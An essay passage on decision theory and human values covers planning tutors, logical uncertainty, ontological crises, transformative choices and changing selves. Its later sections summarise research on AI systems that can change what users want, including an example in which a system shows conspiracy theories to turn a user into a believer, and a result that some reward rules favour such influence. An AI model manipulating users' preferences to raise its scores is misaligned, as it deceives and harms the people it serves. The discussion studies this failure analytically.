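Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tried this with a computer game. The player moves a spider in three steps from the centre of a web to its edge, gaining or losing money at each step. The amounts are hidden, and clicking on a location to reveal its amount costs $1. The player gains or loses $2 or $4 at the first step, $4 or $8 at the second, and $24 or $48 at the third.

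The researchers treated planning itself as a series of decisions. After each click, the player can click again or start moving. Working backwards from the end of the game, a computer calculated the long-run value Q(*b*, *c*) of making click *c* when the player's beliefs about the web are *b*. The cost of a poor click is then

loss(*b*, *c*) = (highest Q available) − Q(*b*, *c*)

The best procedure was simply to look at the possible last steps first and, if one of them held $48, to go there at once without checking the route. This worked because the first two steps couldn't change the total enough to matter.

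One group practised with feedback on their planning. After a poor click, they had to wait, and the wait was longer if the loss was greater. The screen also showed where they should have clicked. A second group received feedback only on their first move, and a third received none. Everyone then played without feedback. In the table, 0 is the average score for moving at random and 100 is the score of the best known procedure. Each row comes from a separate experiment.

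| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A five-step game about flights | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The flight game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A web with equal stakes at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

People in the second group learned from their feedback which move would have been best for someone who could see every reward, so a player who had planned perfectly but been unlucky could get a penalty. Having this standard did not give them a procedure for finding the next right move, and on the first test they did no better than people who received no feedback.

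The group trained on its planning led the group without feedback by at least 17 points on the first four tests, but by only about 8 on the road trip, the test least like its training. In that test, players looked up hotel prices in a search engine and had to end the trip in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. The best plan was again to check the possible endings first. People trained on their planning did so in 46% of trips, compared with 39% in each of the other two groups. They scored slightly higher than the group with feedback on moves, but the difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the backward strategy in a game where it was not especially useful. Callaway and colleagues think researchers need to solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

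*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* later reported similar success with a different skill, deciding when to rely on memory and when to use reminders. One group predicted their own accuracy in five practice rounds and then saw how well they had done. Afterwards they judged their memory more accurately, and their use of reminders was closer to the best strategy for each of them. The other group practised without predictions or feedback, so making predictions may have helped even without the feedback.

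In the spider game, the researchers supplied everything an adviser normally has to find out. They wrote the utilities on the spider's web, fixed the chance of each reward, and used the $1 fee as a stand-in for mental effort. To explain why planning matters, Callaway and colleagues describe someone choosing between starting a manuscript and watching a video. A tutor could teach this person to think about the long run first, but it could not tell them whether a finished manuscript is worth 48 or 4.

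### Arithmetic that nobody has done yet

Limits on thinking also cause trouble for the prior. Suppose someone offers a woman a $30 ticket that pays $100 if 3,127 is prime. She can see that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and nearly half of the numbers of that size that pass this test are prime. She therefore assigns a probability of 0.47 to its being prime and values the ticket at $47.

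But 3,127 is 53 × 59. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, so they require her to value the ticket at nothing. In Savage's theory, the ticket is the same act as a blank piece of paper, because it pays in no possible state of the world. Someone who meets his conditions has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows.

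This ideal reasoner would never have a reason to do arithmetic, but the woman has one. If she buys the ticket now, she expects to gain $17. If she does the long division first, she will buy the ticket only if the number is prime, and by her present estimate she expects to gain 0.47 × $70, or about $33. The division is therefore worth doing if she values the time and effort it takes at less than about $16. Resource rationality depends on calculations like this, which use probabilities that a perfect prior would rule out.

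Logical induction is a less demanding theory. As Abram Demski describes it in the LessWrong post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), people may revise their expectations however they like, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a Dutch book. The woman's 0.47 could then be acceptable until she does the division. The theory does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

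### Scoring complete worlds

In the same post, Demski argues that utility should not be a function of complete worlds. The view he attacks assumes that beliefs are about complete physical states of the universe, that a utility function gives each state a number, and that a computer program could calculate that number.

On this view, a woman who cares about her mother's happiness needs a utility function that can compute whether her mother is happy from the positions of all the particles in the universe. She has no such function, and she had this preference before she heard of particles.

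Demski prefers to give scores to events, as in Jeffrey's theory. Andy did this when he gave 80 to the safe job without describing the rest of the universe. The scores still have to be consistent. If Andy might have a good manager or a bad one in the safe job, 80 has to be the average of the scores for those two possibilities, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. But he only has to divide the possibilities as finely as the decision requires.

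Demski also uses a puzzle about a button. Pushing it is worth 10, whichever day you do it, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that tries to score a complete history of the world has to search the days for a push, and if there is none, it searches forever. So no program can calculate this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

Someone who scores events can decide using probabilities, without inspecting an endless future. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Her prospects are worth 0 at the start. After one day without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to 2/3 and her prospects fall to about −3.3. After two days without a push, they fall to −6. She can see that she should push the button now and take the 10.

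A reviewer of the post found this unconvincing because scoring events doesn't always avoid the difficulty. For example, if the button gets pushed only when a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops, no program can calculate the probability that it gets pushed. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs preferences like the one about the button, and said that Demski had not explained how to construct the events or revise their scores.

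Demski admitted in reply that the dichotomy was false, since utility could depend on complete worlds without being computable, and that he had set it up to make several points at once. The argument about the button matters little to someone choosing a job, but the argument about particles matters more, because an adviser asking for scores has to ask about things the client can think about.

### When a concept disappears

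The things people can think about also change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an artificial agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function now refers to something missing from its picture of the world.

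De Blanc's repair is to translate each state in the new picture into states in the old one, then use the old scores. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to be at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

A program searches for two translations, one from the new picture to the old and one from the old to the new. After translation, it compares the two pictures' predictions of how the agent will move and what it will see. It starts from random translations and makes small changes that reduce the mismatch. The best of ten attempts gave the matches in the second column below. The last two columns show the translated scores for de Blanc's goal and for another possible goal, in which each step to the right in the old corridor was worth one more point.

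| New location | Old location it matches | Score if only the right-hand end counts | Score if each step right adds a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If the agent cared about reaching the right-hand end, it seems sensible for it to still go there. But in the old corridor, that end was also three steps from the left, and if the agent cared about that distance, it should now stop at location 4. Both goals gave the old locations the same scores, so no translation of those scores can distinguish between them.

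People face the same problem with more at stake. A man who has always wanted to please God may stop believing. A method that matches predictions would pick out whatever in his new picture of the world explains the same experiences, such as the calm he felt after praying. He may reply that he never prayed to feel calm. To advise him, a friend would have to ask what he valued about pleasing God and whether any of it survives his loss of belief.

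De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computation when the models are large. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their concepts change.

### Deciding whether to become a parent

In other cases, a person's picture of the world stays the same but the choice changes what they want. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes their central preferences. Her main example is having a first child. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she argued in 2014 that nobody can make such a decision rationally. A woman who has never had a child can't know how good it would be for her, and the values she would use to judge it may not be the ones she has afterwards.

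Some critics reply that people can learn a lot beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that if such a person knows enough, having a child will not be transformative for her.

Other parents' reports help too, but they can mislead. In an example from Sarah Moss, half of the people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, so a woman who plans to decline one can't use the 50% figure. She may also belong, without knowing it, to a group whose experiences are unusual. But this is a familiar statistical problem, and it usually calls for a wider range of probabilities, which an adviser can handle.

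Better information would not solve the problem of changing values. Richard Pettigrew wrote about this problem after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he treats himself as a group of past, present and future selves who may want different things. His rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) combines a person's present probabilities with a weighted average of the utilities of all their selves.

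Suppose a man gives a childless life 60 and life as a parent 40. If he stays childless, his values will not change. If he adopts, he will come to give life as a parent 90. Ignoring his past selves, let *w* be the weight on his present values. Then

value of adopting = 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 50*w*

value of staying childless = 60

He should adopt if *w* is below 0.6. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he would hate being a parent and score it only 20, his future self's average score falls from 90 to 76, and he should adopt only if *w* is below about 0.44.

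The rule doesn't determine *w*. According to the summary published by the University of Bristol, most of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights. The scores of the man's two selves must also be on a common scale. Halving all his future self's scores would leave the preferences they represent unchanged, but parenthood would then score 45 and he should stay childless whatever the weights. He has to judge whether he would care about being a parent as strongly as he now cares about his freedom, and neither self's rankings include that comparison.

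### Which Bob should decide?

The future self may also exist only because somebody wanted to produce it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would score the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who would score the next one 100. Both the original Bob and the believer would want the system to follow their current preference even if their beliefs later changed.

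Suppose leaving Bob alone scores 0 and there are three steps. If each step counts as Bob sees it at the time, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. By the original Bob's values it scores −300, and by the believer's it scores 300. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts:

| Evaluation that counts | Should the system show Bob the theories? | Main weakness |
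|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Yes | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Yes | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | No | Can hold him to values he would outgrow |
| The one he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping him beyond that |
| His at each moment, with no influence allowed | No | May allow hardly any help |
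| His now, looking only one step ahead | No | Misses harm that comes later |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Every Bob's, so that none is worse off than without the system | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that uses a person's starting values seems safest for Bob but would advise Derek badly. In this example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. The system would encourage him to write, and would keep encouraging him even while he hated it.

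Looking only one step ahead does not prevent harmful influence either. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust later. Looking further ahead would reveal that harm, but it also gives a system time to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if the period is long enough, the first rule in the table will favour influence whenever the changed person would be more satisfied on average.

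The same numbers can also describe a good influence, such as piano lessons for a child who hates the first one and loves the rest. Many people would say that the later values should count here, but not with the conspiracy theories. They are relying on a view about which changes are legitimate, so no rule that uses only the scores can give the answer they want in both cases.

Asking for approval afterwards has the same weakness. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein noticed that if a nudge changes someone's values, that person may approve of it only because it worked. Pettigrew has proposed using his weighted average as the test instead, which would also count the person's earlier values.

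### Standards that go with a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that satisfying preferences is the right aim. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which is not always what its user currently prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for learning a person's utilities in narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values against each other on one scale.

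Human professions already work partly this way. A doctor asks what a patient wants, but she also has duties that don't depend on his answer, such as telling him the truth about his test results. A careers adviser who met Derek could tell him how poets describe their lives, check that he had understood, and refuse to pressure him, all without deciding whether the ambitious Derek or the unhappy poet is right.

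A role can settle Bob's case too. The people affected by a video service might agree that it must not change viewers' beliefs to keep them watching. The system would then not try to change Bob's beliefs, and nobody would need to compare −300 with 300.

However, the people affected include Bob, and his view of the agreement depends on when somebody asks him. If the service had already turned him and thousands of others into believers, they might vote to drop the rule. Somebody would still have to decide whether those votes should count. Roles are also less useful to people making their own decisions. The man thinking about adoption could learn what a good parent does and still not know whether to become one.

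Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are setting out a research programme, not offering a decisive argument for any one claim. Their proposal is most useful for limiting what an adviser may do when the client's values are likely to change, but it does not rank the options those limits allow.

### Can a richer utility function do the same work?

A defender of utility functions can reply that all these cases only require the function to include more of what matters. It could count the effort of thinking against a choice, include the values of future selves, and penalise an adviser who breaks the rules of a role.

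*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that any single function could do this. It argues that living things evolved many separate ways of telling good from bad, at different times and for different situations, and that human values are too complex and implicit to be captured by a formula. These are good reasons to expect that nobody will write the function down, but they don't prove that none exists, because even very complicated preferences can be consistent.

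The defender has a good case on the narrower question of what a utility function can express. Carroll and colleagues themselves write most of their rules as utility functions over complete histories, which include both what happens to Bob and what he wants at each step. But the rules recommend different actions, and adding Bob's state of mind to the description doesn't show which rule to use. If the defender waits to see what the system does and then finds a function that fits, the function won't have guided anyone. The same problem arises when outcomes are described so finely that any behaviour looks consistent.

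A function can guide someone if its extra terms are fixed in advance. Suppose the defender takes the rule that counts Bob's evaluation at each moment, and subtracts 1,000 if the service turns him into a believer. Over *n* steps, showing him the theories then scores

100*n* − 200 − 1,000

For three steps this is −900, so the system leaves Bob alone, as the agreed rule requires. After 12 steps the total reaches 0, and from the thirteenth step onwards the function recommends turning him into a believer, although the rule never recommends that.

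The defender could make the penalty larger, but a long enough period would outweigh any finite penalty. An infinite penalty would violate the continuity condition, since even the smallest risk of influencing Bob would then outweigh every possible benefit. A finite penalty may be the better guide in some cases. Most people would let a doctor break a minor rule to save a life, and to choose a number they have to say how much benefit would justify an exception. But they have to decide whether the rule has exceptions before they choose the number.

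The same is true for the man thinking about adoption. If he decides, for reasons that have nothing to do with children, that his present and future selves should count equally, the formula gives adoption 65 and he should adopt. If he picks *w* after he has made up his mind, the result only reflects that decision.

He also would not have to consult the full function each time. As in the spider game, someone could calculate a simple procedure that does well under the function and teach it to him. The calculation needs scores for the possible outcomes. Callaway and colleagues invented their game, so they could assign the scores on its web themselves, but the man would first have to decide how much each of his selves should count.
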